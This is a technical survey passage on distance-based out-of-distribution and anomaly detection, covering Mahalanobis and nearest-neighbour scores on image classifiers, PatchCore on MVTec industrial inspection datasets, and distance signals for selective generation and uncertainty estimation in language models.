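The subtraction can hide how unusual an image is. A dog picture at (4, 60), twenty standard deviations out in lighting, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 400 but a relative distance of only −0.94. The subtracted quantity can also be a good detector. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that a Mahalanobis score that ignores class labels did almost as well as the original. Relative distance may therefore discard useful evidence when unfamiliar images are far from the training data.

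### The k-th neighbour among feature vectors

Mahalanobis distance describes each class by a single Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard statistical test to the features of a trained network, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. They went back to the k-th-neighbour distance used for tables, with one change. The detector first divides every feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1:

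z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

score(x) = r_k(z) = distance from z to the k-th closest of the n stored training vectors

Between vectors of length 1, distance depends only on the angle between them.

Dividing each vector by its length helps because a normal image can be far from the stored vectors just because its own vector is long. If the stored vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 10), a normal image at (22, 1) points in almost the same direction as the first but is 12.0 away from it, while an unfamiliar image at (3, 3) is only 7.6 from either. After the division, the normal image is 0.05 from its nearest neighbour and the unfamiliar one is 0.77 from its own. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and that normalizing lengths cut FPR95 by 61 percentage points on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

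They compared neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance on the same networks. Half of the networks had standard training. The others had contrastive training, which explicitly pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The unfamiliar images were mostly textures, scenes and other far cases:

| Training data | Training method | Mahalanobis: AUROC, FPR95 | k-th neighbour: AUROC, FPR95 |
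|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 0.865, 37.9% | 0.946, 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 0.972, 16.5% | 0.979, 11.1% |
| ImageNet | standard | 0.555, 87.4% | 0.844, 54.7% |
| ImageNet | contrastive | 0.801, 63.2% | 0.909, 38.5% |

Neighbour distance does better on average in every row, but not on every kind of image. With standard training on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 9.2% of the house numbers, compared with 28.0% for neighbour distance. On pictures of places, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 83.5%, compared with 47.8% for neighbour distance.

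Sun and colleagues also tried LOF, the local density ratio, on the contrastive CIFAR-10 features, and its FPR95 was 40.1%, compared with 11.1% for neighbour distance. The reference set for neighbour distance can be small. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to match, FPR95 was almost unchanged at 54.3%.

### When a threshold on neighbour distance is optimal

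Sun and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a threshold on r_k matches the best possible rule. Let ε be the share of incoming images that are unfamiliar, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar feature vectors. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an image at z is familiar is

P(familiar | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)]

The Bayes-optimal rule accepts the image when this probability is at least some level β, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A detector needs both densities to use this rule. It can estimate p_in from the k-th-neighbour distance using the same density formula as for tables, but with the exponent reduced by one because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere.

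There are no data from which to estimate p_out. Sun and colleagues assume that unfamiliar images never fall where familiar ones are dense, and are equally likely to fall anywhere else. In the dense region, the probability of being familiar is then 1, and the rule accepts. Everywhere else p_out equals a constant c₀, so the probability depends only on p_in, and the rule accepts when

p_in(z) ≥ β ε c₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)]

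With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, for example, the rule accepts an image if the familiar density is at least a ninth of c₀. Since estimated density falls as r_k rises, this means accepting every image whose r_k is below a threshold. The theorem applies only to the rule calculated from estimated densities, which approaches the true rule as the training set grows, provided that k also grows, but more slowly.

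The result depends heavily on unfamiliar images being spread evenly, but a new class would normally form a cluster. In an example with ε still at 0.1, p_in is 0.5 and p_out is 10 at point A in feature space, where the new class clusters. At point B, p_in is 0.2 and p_out is 0.1. An image is familiar with probability 0.31 at A and 0.95 at B, so with β = 0.5 the optimal rule rejects A and accepts B. But familiar images are denser at A, so r_k is smaller there, and any threshold on r_k that accepts B also accepts A. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about near cases.

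### Mahalanobis++ and the length of feature vectors

Müller and Hein (2025) showed in *Mahalanobis++* that Mahalanobis distance did so badly on ImageNet partly because of the varying lengths of feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal, for the same reason that distances become similar in a table with many columns. In several strong networks, Müller and Hein found that lengths varied widely, both within classes and between them. A single shared covariance fits such data poorly because it is too narrow for classes with long feature vectors and too wide for classes with short ones.

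As a result, the score partly measured the length of an image's feature vector. Images with longer vectors scored as more unusual, whether or not they were familiar. A plain black picture activates the network weakly and produces a short vector, so the detector could accept it as normal. A detector using a network called SwinV2 failed on 10 of 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as noise and single colours, where failing meant accepting at least 10% of the images in a set.

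Mahalanobis++ fixes this by dividing each feature vector by its length, as Sun and colleagues did. It calculates the class means and covariance from the normalized training features, and normalizes each new feature vector before scoring it. With this change, SwinV2 failed none of the 17 sets. SwinV2's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar photographs that people had checked for accidental ImageNet objects.

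Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five collections of unfamiliar images. Normalizing feature lengths lowered the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. Neighbour distance averaged 48.9%, and relative Mahalanobis distance averaged 41.8%, or 38.9% with normalized lengths. Normalization improved results for 41 of the networks. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg. The transformers' feature lengths already behaved much as a Gaussian would predict, so normalizing them removed information without fixing anything.

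### Near and far cases in 2025 and 2026

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, added another term to Mahalanobis++. A familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the class means vary a lot. An unfamiliar image is often moderately far from every mean. MahaVar therefore lowers the anomaly score in proportion to the variance of these distances. Kim and Yoon tested it with three ImageNet networks. The table averages their results over two near collections (SSB-Hard and NINCO) and three far ones (iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O):

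| Method | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR95 | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.748 | 78.4% | 0.847 | 58.4% |
| k-th neighbour | 0.737 | 82.3% | 0.898 | 50.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 | 79.4% | 0.862 | 51.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.785 | 70.2% | 0.939 | 32.2% |
| MahaVar | 0.800 | 67.5% | 0.944 | 29.6% |

Every distance method beats the classifier's own confidence on far images. The older distance methods do slightly worse than confidence on near images, and even MahaVar accepts two thirds of the unfamiliar images there. MahaVar has a small advantage because Kim and Yoon set the weight of its variance term using separate images from OpenImage-O, one of the far collections.

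The methods rank differently on the smaller datasets. Averaged over near and far images, neighbour distance had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10 (0.918, against 0.911 for MahaVar). On CIFAR-100, MahaVar had the highest AUROC at 0.838, while neighbour distance reached only 0.784.

Other recent methods combine distances or retrain the network. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds a neighbour-distance score to a Mahalanobis score, arguing that Mahalanobis distance works well mainly for images very unlike the training data. *MM++* (2026) reports that X-Mahalanobis, which fine-tunes the network on the training set, had the best overall results on ImageNet with one vision transformer.

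The hardest test so far comes from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 of its validation images that carry an ImageNet label but show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors with each of eight networks. These are the best results for the network that classified most accurately, EVA02-L:

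| Unfamiliar images | Lowest FPR95 of 21 detectors |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the detector that did best on each collection, which an operator could not know in advance. Across all eight networks, the lowest FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%, from relative Mahalanobis distance with normalized lengths. Neighbour distance on the same network had an FPR95 of 84.0%. Variants of Mahalanobis distance did best on six of the eight networks, but usually by only a few points.

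Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks trained to match pictures with text, which can compare an image with names of things outside the 1,000 classes. For the best of these networks, FPR95 was 71.8% without extra names, 51.3% with names that a language model suggested as close relatives of the known classes, and 6.0% with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The network's features therefore distinguished most of the new objects from the known ones, but a score based only on the known classes did not.

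### How the network and its training change the ranking

Changing only how a classifier is trained can reverse which distance method works better. Müller and Hein tested two versions of ResNet-50 on the same unfamiliar images. With contrastive training, neighbour distance did better, with an FPR95 of 47.0% against 95.5% for plain Mahalanobis distance, much as Sun and colleagues would predict. With a different training recipe, Mahalanobis distance did better, at 49.5% against 67.8%.

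Differences within a single architecture can be just as large. Müller and Hein tested four versions of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, all pretrained on the same large image collection. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 25.7% on one version and 54.2% on another, even though the second classified ImageNet slightly more accurately. With Mahalanobis++, the range narrowed to 27.5% to 38.2%.

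Fine-tuning also affects which distance works better. Ren and colleagues tested a pretrained vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. Before fine-tuning, relative distance had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.672 for plain Mahalanobis distance. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, plain distance was slightly better, at 0.944 compared with 0.931. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions, which left little for the subtraction to correct.

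More training can make the detector worse. When Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify bacterial DNA, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between an early checkpoint and the end of training, while the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531.

Methods that don't measure distance are at least as sensitive to the choice of network. In Kim and Yoon's tests, ASH, which prunes and rescales the features before the final layer, was among the best methods on ResNet-50. But on two transformers its average AUROC was about 0.23, which means it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones.

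Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on smaller datasets. With a convolutional network trained from scratch, scores based on the size of the class outputs did best on images near the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images got farther from it. With fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions in which training data vary. Mahalanobis++ usually beat plain Mahalanobis distance but rarely reached the leading group. On ImageNet, by contrast, it ranked first more often than any other score.

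Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which detectors would suit a network from its training features alone, using measures such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. The predictions worked well between two similar convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of detectors did about as well as a predicted shortlist of the same length, so an engineer who changes the network still has to test the detector again.

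## Factory inspection by comparison with stored images of good parts

A camera above an assembly line photographs the same kind of part thousands of times, from the same position and usually under the same lamps, so images of good parts look almost alike. A scratch, dent or stain visibly changes a small area of the image. These images suit a distance-based detector far better than the varied photographs in ImageNet do.

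Distance works much less well when there are few stored images that closely match the item being inspected. *Kaputt* (2025), a dataset of damaged retail goods, shows many different items in many poses, often with few undamaged images of each item. No anomaly detector tested on it exceeded an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced PatchCore, the best-known detector for factory images, in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. PatchCore scores small areas of an image separately, because a feature vector for the whole image would average over everything in view and could miss a thin scratch.

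### How PatchCore scores a part

PatchCore uses a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and does not train it further. The network processes an image in four successive blocks, each producing a grid of feature vectors, one for each position in the image. PatchCore takes the grids from the second and third blocks. Roth and colleagues avoided the last block because its features have lost local detail and are specialized for telling ImageNet classes apart, which helps little when every image shows the same kind of object, such as a screw.

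For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the second block's grid has 28 by 28 positions. PatchCore averages each vector with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square, so small shifts of the part matter less. It does the same for the third block's coarser grid, enlarges that grid to 28 by 28, and joins the two grids. The result is 784 feature vectors, each describing a small area of the image, called a patch.

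The patches from all the good images form the reference set. For a new image, PatchCore finds the nearest-neighbour distance of every patch and takes the largest:

image score = the largest value, over all patches p in the new image, of (distance from p to the closest stored patch)

One strange patch is therefore enough to reject a part. PatchCore then multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1, which is higher if the matching stored patch is itself far from other stored patches. This makes the detector stricter about patches that resemble only a rare kind of normal patch. The local outlier factor does the opposite, allowing larger distances where normal data are sparse.

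PatchCore draws a defect map by putting the patch scores back in their places on the grid, enlarging the grid to the size of the image and blurring it slightly. An inspector can then see which area caused the alarm.

### Choosing a covering subset

With 209 images of good bottles, the reference set has 163,856 patches, and scoring one new image means calculating about 128 million distances. Many of the patches are nearly identical, so PatchCore keeps only a small subset. The subset should minimize the largest distance from any original patch to its closest kept patch. Finding the best subset would take far too long, so PatchCore builds one greedily, each time adding the patch whose closest kept patch is farthest away.

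Suppose PatchCore may keep three of eight patches, each described by a single number. The patches at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 show plain glass, those at 5 and 5.2 show the rim, and the one at 9 shows a logo.

1. It starts with an arbitrary patch, here the one at 0.
2. The patch at 9 is farthest away, so it comes next.
3. The patch at 5 is now 4 from its closest kept patch, while the one at 5.2 is 3.8 away and the glass patches are at most 0.4 away. PatchCore adds the patch at 5.

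All eight patches are now within 0.4 of a kept patch. A random choice of three patches would omit the logo five times out of eight, and every good logo would then score at least 3.8.

The greedy rule doesn't always choose the best subset. Keeping 0.2 instead of 0 would bring every patch within 0.2 of a kept one. But with exact distances, the largest gap the greedy rule leaves is at most twice that of the best subset. PatchCore saves time by calculating distances on shortened versions of the vectors, so this guarantee holds only approximately.

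Using the subset also means that the score mainly measures whether good parts contain anything similar to the patch being tested. In a table, nearest-neighbour distance reflects density because common kinds of row appear many times. Here the subset contains one of the five glass patches and the only logo patch, so glass no longer appears more often than the logo.

Mistakes in the reference set are therefore more serious with the greedy rule than with a random subset. If the patch at 9 showed a chip in a bottle wrongly labelled as good, the greedy rule would pick it second, and similar chips would score close to zero. A random subset would usually leave that patch out.

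When Roth and colleagues kept only 1% of the patches, AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.990 and the time per image fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. During testing, the detector used less than 30% of the stored patches in the full set but nearly 95% of those in the 1% subset.

### Near-perfect results on MVTec AD

These results come from MVTec AD, a dataset that the software company MVTec released in 2019. It has 5,354 images in 15 categories, ten of objects such as screws and five of textures such as leather. The training images show only good examples. With a quarter of the patches stored, PatchCore reached an average AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.979 for the best earlier method. It misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, using the threshold that worked best on those same images. Combining three networks and using larger images raised AUROC to 0.996.

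PatchCore needed few images of good parts. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 60 (toothbrushes) to 391 (hazelnuts) training images per category, and PatchCore matched the previous best method with about a fifth of those images. One reason may be that each image supplies hundreds of patches.

MVTec AD is also unusually easy. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) found that the average scores of good and defective bottle images, which always show the bottle in the same pose, differed by 50.5 times the standard deviation of the good images' scores. The survey *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) criticized the dataset for lighting that is too consistent and parts that are too neatly aligned. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) adds that popular datasets usually contain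 artificial defects photographed in laboratories, and that new methods often fail in real production.

### What changed in MVTec AD 2

By 2025 the leading methods on the older benchmarks often differed by less than one percentage point. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) responded with *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, which contains more than 8,000 images of eight harder subjects. Some are transparent (vials, fruit jelly) or reflective (cans, sheet metal). Others, such as rice, walnuts and wall plugs, lie in overlapping heaps, so even images of defect-free items vary a lot.

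MVTec AD has one lighting condition per category, while MVTec AD 2 has at least four, including underexposed and overexposed images. Its training images use only the regular lighting. One hidden test set keeps that lighting, and another shows the same scenes under a random mixture of conditions. An inspection system should tolerate a change of lighting, which is a covariate shift, but the change moves every patch away from the reference set.

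Many defects are also much smaller. In *SuperAD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that bits of plastic among the rice cover less than 0.1% of the image. If PatchCore first shrinks the image to 256 by 256 pixels, its grid has 1,024 positions. Such a defect fills at most about one of them, and averaging with the neighbours dilutes it further. The original images are up to 4,224 pixels wide (*Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, 2025), and shrinking one that wide to 256 pixels reduces a 16-pixel-wide scratch to a single pixel.

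Small defects were already a weakness on the older dataset, MVTec AD. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, studied a newer detector that had an AUROC of 0.997 on that dataset. They set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of good images. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest defects scored above it. On the public test images of MVTec AD 2, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.634, even after retraining.

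INP-Former has no stored reference set. It summarizes each new image in a few feature vectors and tries to rebuild the image's features from them, on the assumption that it will rebuild defects badly. Its poor result therefore suggests that the new dataset is also hard for methods that don't compare images with stored patches.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The main measure on MVTec AD 2 is the F1 score for individual pixels. It combines precision, the share of marked pixels that are defective, with recall, the share of defective pixels that the detector marks:

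F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the chosen threshold. When defects are small, false alarms lower it sharply, just as they lower precision when faults are rare. If a defect covers 0.1% of an image and a detector marks all of it along with 5% of the good pixels, F1 is about 4%.

The table gives average F1 scores on the two hidden test sets. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results, which come from a public contest. The 2026 result is from *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026).

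| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| MSFlow (best older method in regular lighting) | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL (2025 contest winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

PatchCore's F1 makes its distances look worse than they are, probably in large part because the threshold was badly placed. Another measure, AU-PRO, averages the share of each defect that the detector marks as the threshold is lowered, in this case until it also marks 5% of the good pixels. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, Liang and Osorio Rivera list published AU-PRO scores of 28.8% for PatchCore and 30.8% for EfficientAD, a detector that doesn't store patches. These scores are close, although EfficientAD's F1 was four times as high as PatchCore's.

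Larger images also help. At 512 by 512 pixels, PatchCore's AU-PRO rose to 41.9%, slightly above EfficientAD's 40.0%. Mixed lighting lowered PatchCore to 35.8% and EfficientAD to 25.3%.

SuperAD and SuperADD build directly on PatchCore. They still compare patches with stored patches from good images, but they use newer networks from the DINO family, which were trained on images without labels. SuperADD also divides each image into large overlapping tiles so that it doesn't have to shrink small defects as much. Before storing patches from the training images, it randomly brightens or darkens the images by up to 20% to help the reference set cover other lighting conditions.

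SuperADD sets its threshold using only good images. It holds out an eighth of the training images, finds the distance that 95% of their patch scores fall below, and multiplies it by a constant between 1.3 and 1.5. SuperAD chooses a threshold for each category using labelled defects from the public test set. SuperADD's higher score is therefore more impressive, but SuperADD makes so many changes at once that it is hard to tell which one helped most.

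SuperADD's F1 varied widely between categories. In regular lighting, it was 88.5% on fabric, 26.4% on wall plugs and 11.6% on cans, and on cans it fell to 0.4% in mixed lighting. Roming and colleagues describe some defects on cans as barely visible to the human eye. SuperADD also often missed thin scratches, broken-off pieces of wall plugs and empty vials. An empty vial is a large defect, so image resolution can't explain all of these misses.

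### Structural and logical defects

MVTec LOCO AD, a 2022 dataset of 3,644 images in five categories, separates structural anomalies from logical ones. *UniSLAD* (2026) explains that structural anomalies include scratches, dents and contamination. Logical anomalies break a rule about the whole product, such as when a part is missing or in the wrong place, even though each visible part may be normal.

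Heckler-Kram and colleagues give the example of a bottle of orange juice with a cherry label. If the good images include orange juice with orange labels and cherry juice with cherry labels, the reference set contains patches of both juices and both labels. Every patch of the mislabelled bottle then has a close match, and the image score is low. PatchCore doesn't record which patches appeared together, or where. Ignoring position makes it tolerant of parts that shift between images, but it also means that a patch that is normal in one place is treated as normal in any other. A missing part can also go unnoticed if it exposes background that the reference set already contains.

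A detector can still find the mislabelled bottle by distance if it compares a different quantity, as with the jammed thermometer. Each bottle can be described by two numbers, one for its juice and one for its label, with 0 for orange and 1 for cherry. Good bottles are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The mislabelled bottle, which has orange juice and a cherry label, is at (0, 1), a distance of 1 from both, although each of its values is normal by itself.

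The original MVTec AD dataset hardly tests for logical anomalies. *Contextual Affinity Distillation for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) counts only 37 among the dataset's test images, about 2%, so a detector could miss all of them and still score very well.

On MVTec LOCO AD, even a method designed to find both kinds of defect does worse on logical anomalies. *LogicAL* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.846 for these, compared with 0.936 for structural anomalies. PatchCore does poorly on the dataset as a whole when it has few good images. In a comparison in *TMUAD* (2025) with four good images per category, its AUROC over both kinds was 0.687, compared with 0.863 for LogSAD, which is also designed to detect logical anomalies.

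### Comparing the parts of a product

The most successful methods for logical anomalies compare what an image contains as well as how each patch looks. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes several of them. CSAD divides the image into components, counts the patches in each, and compares these counts with those of good images. SAM-LAD matches the objects in a new image with those in similar good images. If every good box contains two bolts, a box with only one stands out by its count, even if that bolt is perfect.

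*SALAD* (2025) adds a network branch that learns the normal arrangement of components. Its average AUROC on MVTec LOCO AD was 0.961, 3.0 percentage points above the previous best method.

Counting parts can still miss a wrong arrangement. *TMUAD* failed on a box with the right number of pins and compartments because two of the pins were in the same compartment. *PUAD* (2024) points out that some logical anomalies also have no definite location. On the mislabelled bottle, either the juice or the label could be wrong, so there is no single correct area to mark on a defect map.

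Checks for logical anomalies can make a detector worse at finding ordinary defects. In *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026), adding branches for logical anomalies to a detector that used only patch distances lowered its AUROC on MVTec AD from 0.991 to 0.784. The trade-off is avoidable, since SALAD averaged 0.983 on MVTec AD and VisA, another dataset of mostly structural defects. But a factory that only needs to find scratches may be better off with patch distance alone.

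Models trained on both pictures and text can work with very few images of good parts. In the 2025 contest's MVTec LOCO AD track, the winner, FastLogSAD, had an average F1 of 93.6% for whole images, using between one and eight good images per category. A random model scored 77.3%, because most of the test images are anomalous and the contest used the best threshold for each detector. WinCLIP, an earlier method based on a picture-and-text model, scored 78.0%. Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn that the large pretrained models may have been trained on the dataset's images, so they recommend testing such methods on a factory's own private images.

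## Language models that decline unfamiliar text

A factory camera photographs one kind of part, but people can give a summarizing model a recipe, a chat or a legal notice, and it will summarize any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of whether distance from the training data could help models decline unfamiliar text. At the time, developers still commonly built separate models for summarizing and translating. One model in the study had learned to summarize BBC news articles. When given articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it sometimes answered "All images are copyrighted", whatever the article was about.

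### Turning a text into feature vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models that Ren and colleagues tested have an encoder, which computes a feature vector for each token of the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time and computes a feature vector for each of those. Averaging gives one vector z for the whole input and one vector w for the whole output:

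z = (h_1 + … + h_L) / L

w = (g_1 + … + g_T) / T

Here h_1 to h_L are the encoder's final vectors for the L input tokens, and g_1 to g_T are the decoder's for the T output tokens.

Ren and colleagues used 10,000 BBC articles and their published summaries as the reference set. Because the texts are not divided into classes, they fitted just one Gaussian to the article vectors and one to the summary vectors. They then scored each new text by its Mahalanobis distance from the matching mean.

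They also adapted the relative distance that Ren had introduced for image classifiers a year earlier. Their version subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to 10,000 general web pages or, for outputs, to the model's own summaries of those pages. A negative score suggests that a text is more like BBC text than general web text.

### Why the model's own probability is a poor signal

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, so it already has a measure of its own confidence. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity:

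perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × the sum over t of log p(y_t | input, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) )

If the model writes two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16 = 4. That is the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. Higher perplexity means less confidence, so one might expect it to be high on unfamiliar text. These are the AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles:

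| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Relative distance of input | Relative distance of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Chats | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing, because the model was usually more confident on them than on the BBC articles it had trained on. Perplexity depends on how many ways a sentence can continue. A good summary can begin in many ways, which raises its perplexity even when the article is familiar. A stock phrase can be highly predictable after its first word.

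The English-to-French translation model gave similar results. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of about 0.8 or more on eight of nine unfamiliar collections. On the ninth, legal text, the AUROC was 0.389. This low score was arguably correct, because the model translated legal text better than it did held-out text from its own training distribution, and nearly half of the distinct words in the legal text also appeared in the training data.

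### Selective generation

A system that refused all unfamiliar text would withhold good answers. Human raters scored summaries on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.45 for Reddit stories and 0.38 for chats.

Selective generation ranks outputs by a score meant to predict their quality, withholds the lowest-ranked and shows the rest. An operator can plot the average quality of the shown outputs against the share shown to see how withholding more outputs affects quality. If the score is useful, average quality rises as the share shown falls.

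Suppose a model has written ten summaries, A to F from familiar articles, G from another newspaper and H to J from chats. People rate each from 1 to 5. The ranks run from 1 for the least suspicious to 10 for the most:

| Summary | Quality | Perplexity rank | Distance rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
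| F | 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| H | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| I | 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| J | 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The last column is how Ren and colleagues combined the two signals. They converted each score to a percentile rank, because distance and perplexity have different scales, and added the two. Withholding the summaries with the highest ranks gives these average qualities:

| Share shown | Perplexity | Distance | Sum | Perfect ranking |
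|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| 60% | 3.83 | 3.67 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| 40% | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.50 |

Filtering by perplexity never removes J, a confident stock phrase. Filtering by distance removes G, a good summary of an unfamiliar article, before F, a bad summary of a familiar one. When 60% of outputs are shown, filtering by the sum of the two signals has removed F and J and kept G. When 80% are shown, the sum does slightly worse than either signal alone because it removes H first.

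For summarization, people rated 400 summaries, 100 from each of four collections. Ren and colleagues measured agreement between scores and ratings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across all 400 summaries, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the relative distance of the output and 0.415 for their sum. The area under the quality curve was 0.458 with perplexity, 0.474 with distance and 0.478 with the sum. For translation, where an automatic measure replaced the human ratings, the area was 0.627 with perplexity, 0.623 with distance and 0.647 with the sum.

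These gains are modest and depend on the mixture of texts. Distance helped mainly by removing Reddit stories and chats, which made up half of the test and had the worst summaries. Among the BBC summaries alone, distance had a τ of only 0.053, compared with 0.256 for perplexity, so it would add almost nothing for an operator who receives only BBC articles.

A method can be better at detecting unfamiliar text but worse at filtering out poor summaries. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell BBC vectors from web vectors. Using output vectors, it detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.989, higher than that of relative distance. But it rated these articles about as unfamiliar as chats, even though the articles' summaries were much better. Its area under the quality curve was 0.441, lower than even perplexity's.

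### What averaging hides

PatchCore scores small areas of an image separately because an average over the whole image could hide a scratch. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to averaging tokens. Suppose every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

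AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted averages. It learns from familiar texts which tokens each average should emphasize, then compares a text's averages with those for the whole training set. If all the weights are equal, the score reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC experiment with four collections of unfamiliar text. With the input vectors, the average FPR95 was 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance, 60.6% for the k-th-neighbour distance, 27.8% for the best earlier method and 4.7% for AP-OOD. Mahalanobis distance and AP-OOD differed most on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where Mahalanobis distance accepted 92.2% as familiar and AP-OOD accepted 12.9%.

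Translation was much harder. AP-OOD accepted 70.4% of the unfamiliar sentences, compared with 77.1% for perplexity and more than 80% for Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity is competitive here because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries, so low confidence is a better sign that the text is unfamiliar.

That conflicts with the earlier results. On the eight translation collections that both studies used, perplexity's average AUROC was 0.46 for Ren and colleagues and 0.72 for Hofmann and colleagues. Each group trained its own model, one for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000, which may explain part of the difference.

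### Catching wrong answers from large language models

Current large language models handle many tasks, and operators often care more about whether an answer is wrong than whether the question is unfamiliar. Studies of withholding answers that are likely to be wrong often report the prediction-rejection ratio, which compares a score's ranking of the answers with a perfect ranking. In the example with ten summaries, showing only the top-ranked 60% raises average quality by 1.17 under a perfect ranking and by 0.83 under perplexity, which is 71% of the possible gain. The prediction-rejection ratio makes the same comparison using the area under the whole curve of average quality against the share of answers shown. A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than withholding answers at random, and a negative value is worse than random.

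Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested distance on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two models with downloadable weights. When they represented each answer by one averaged vector, the ratio was usually near zero or negative. Measuring each token's distance separately and then averaging worked better on nearly every dataset, especially with features from the middle layers.

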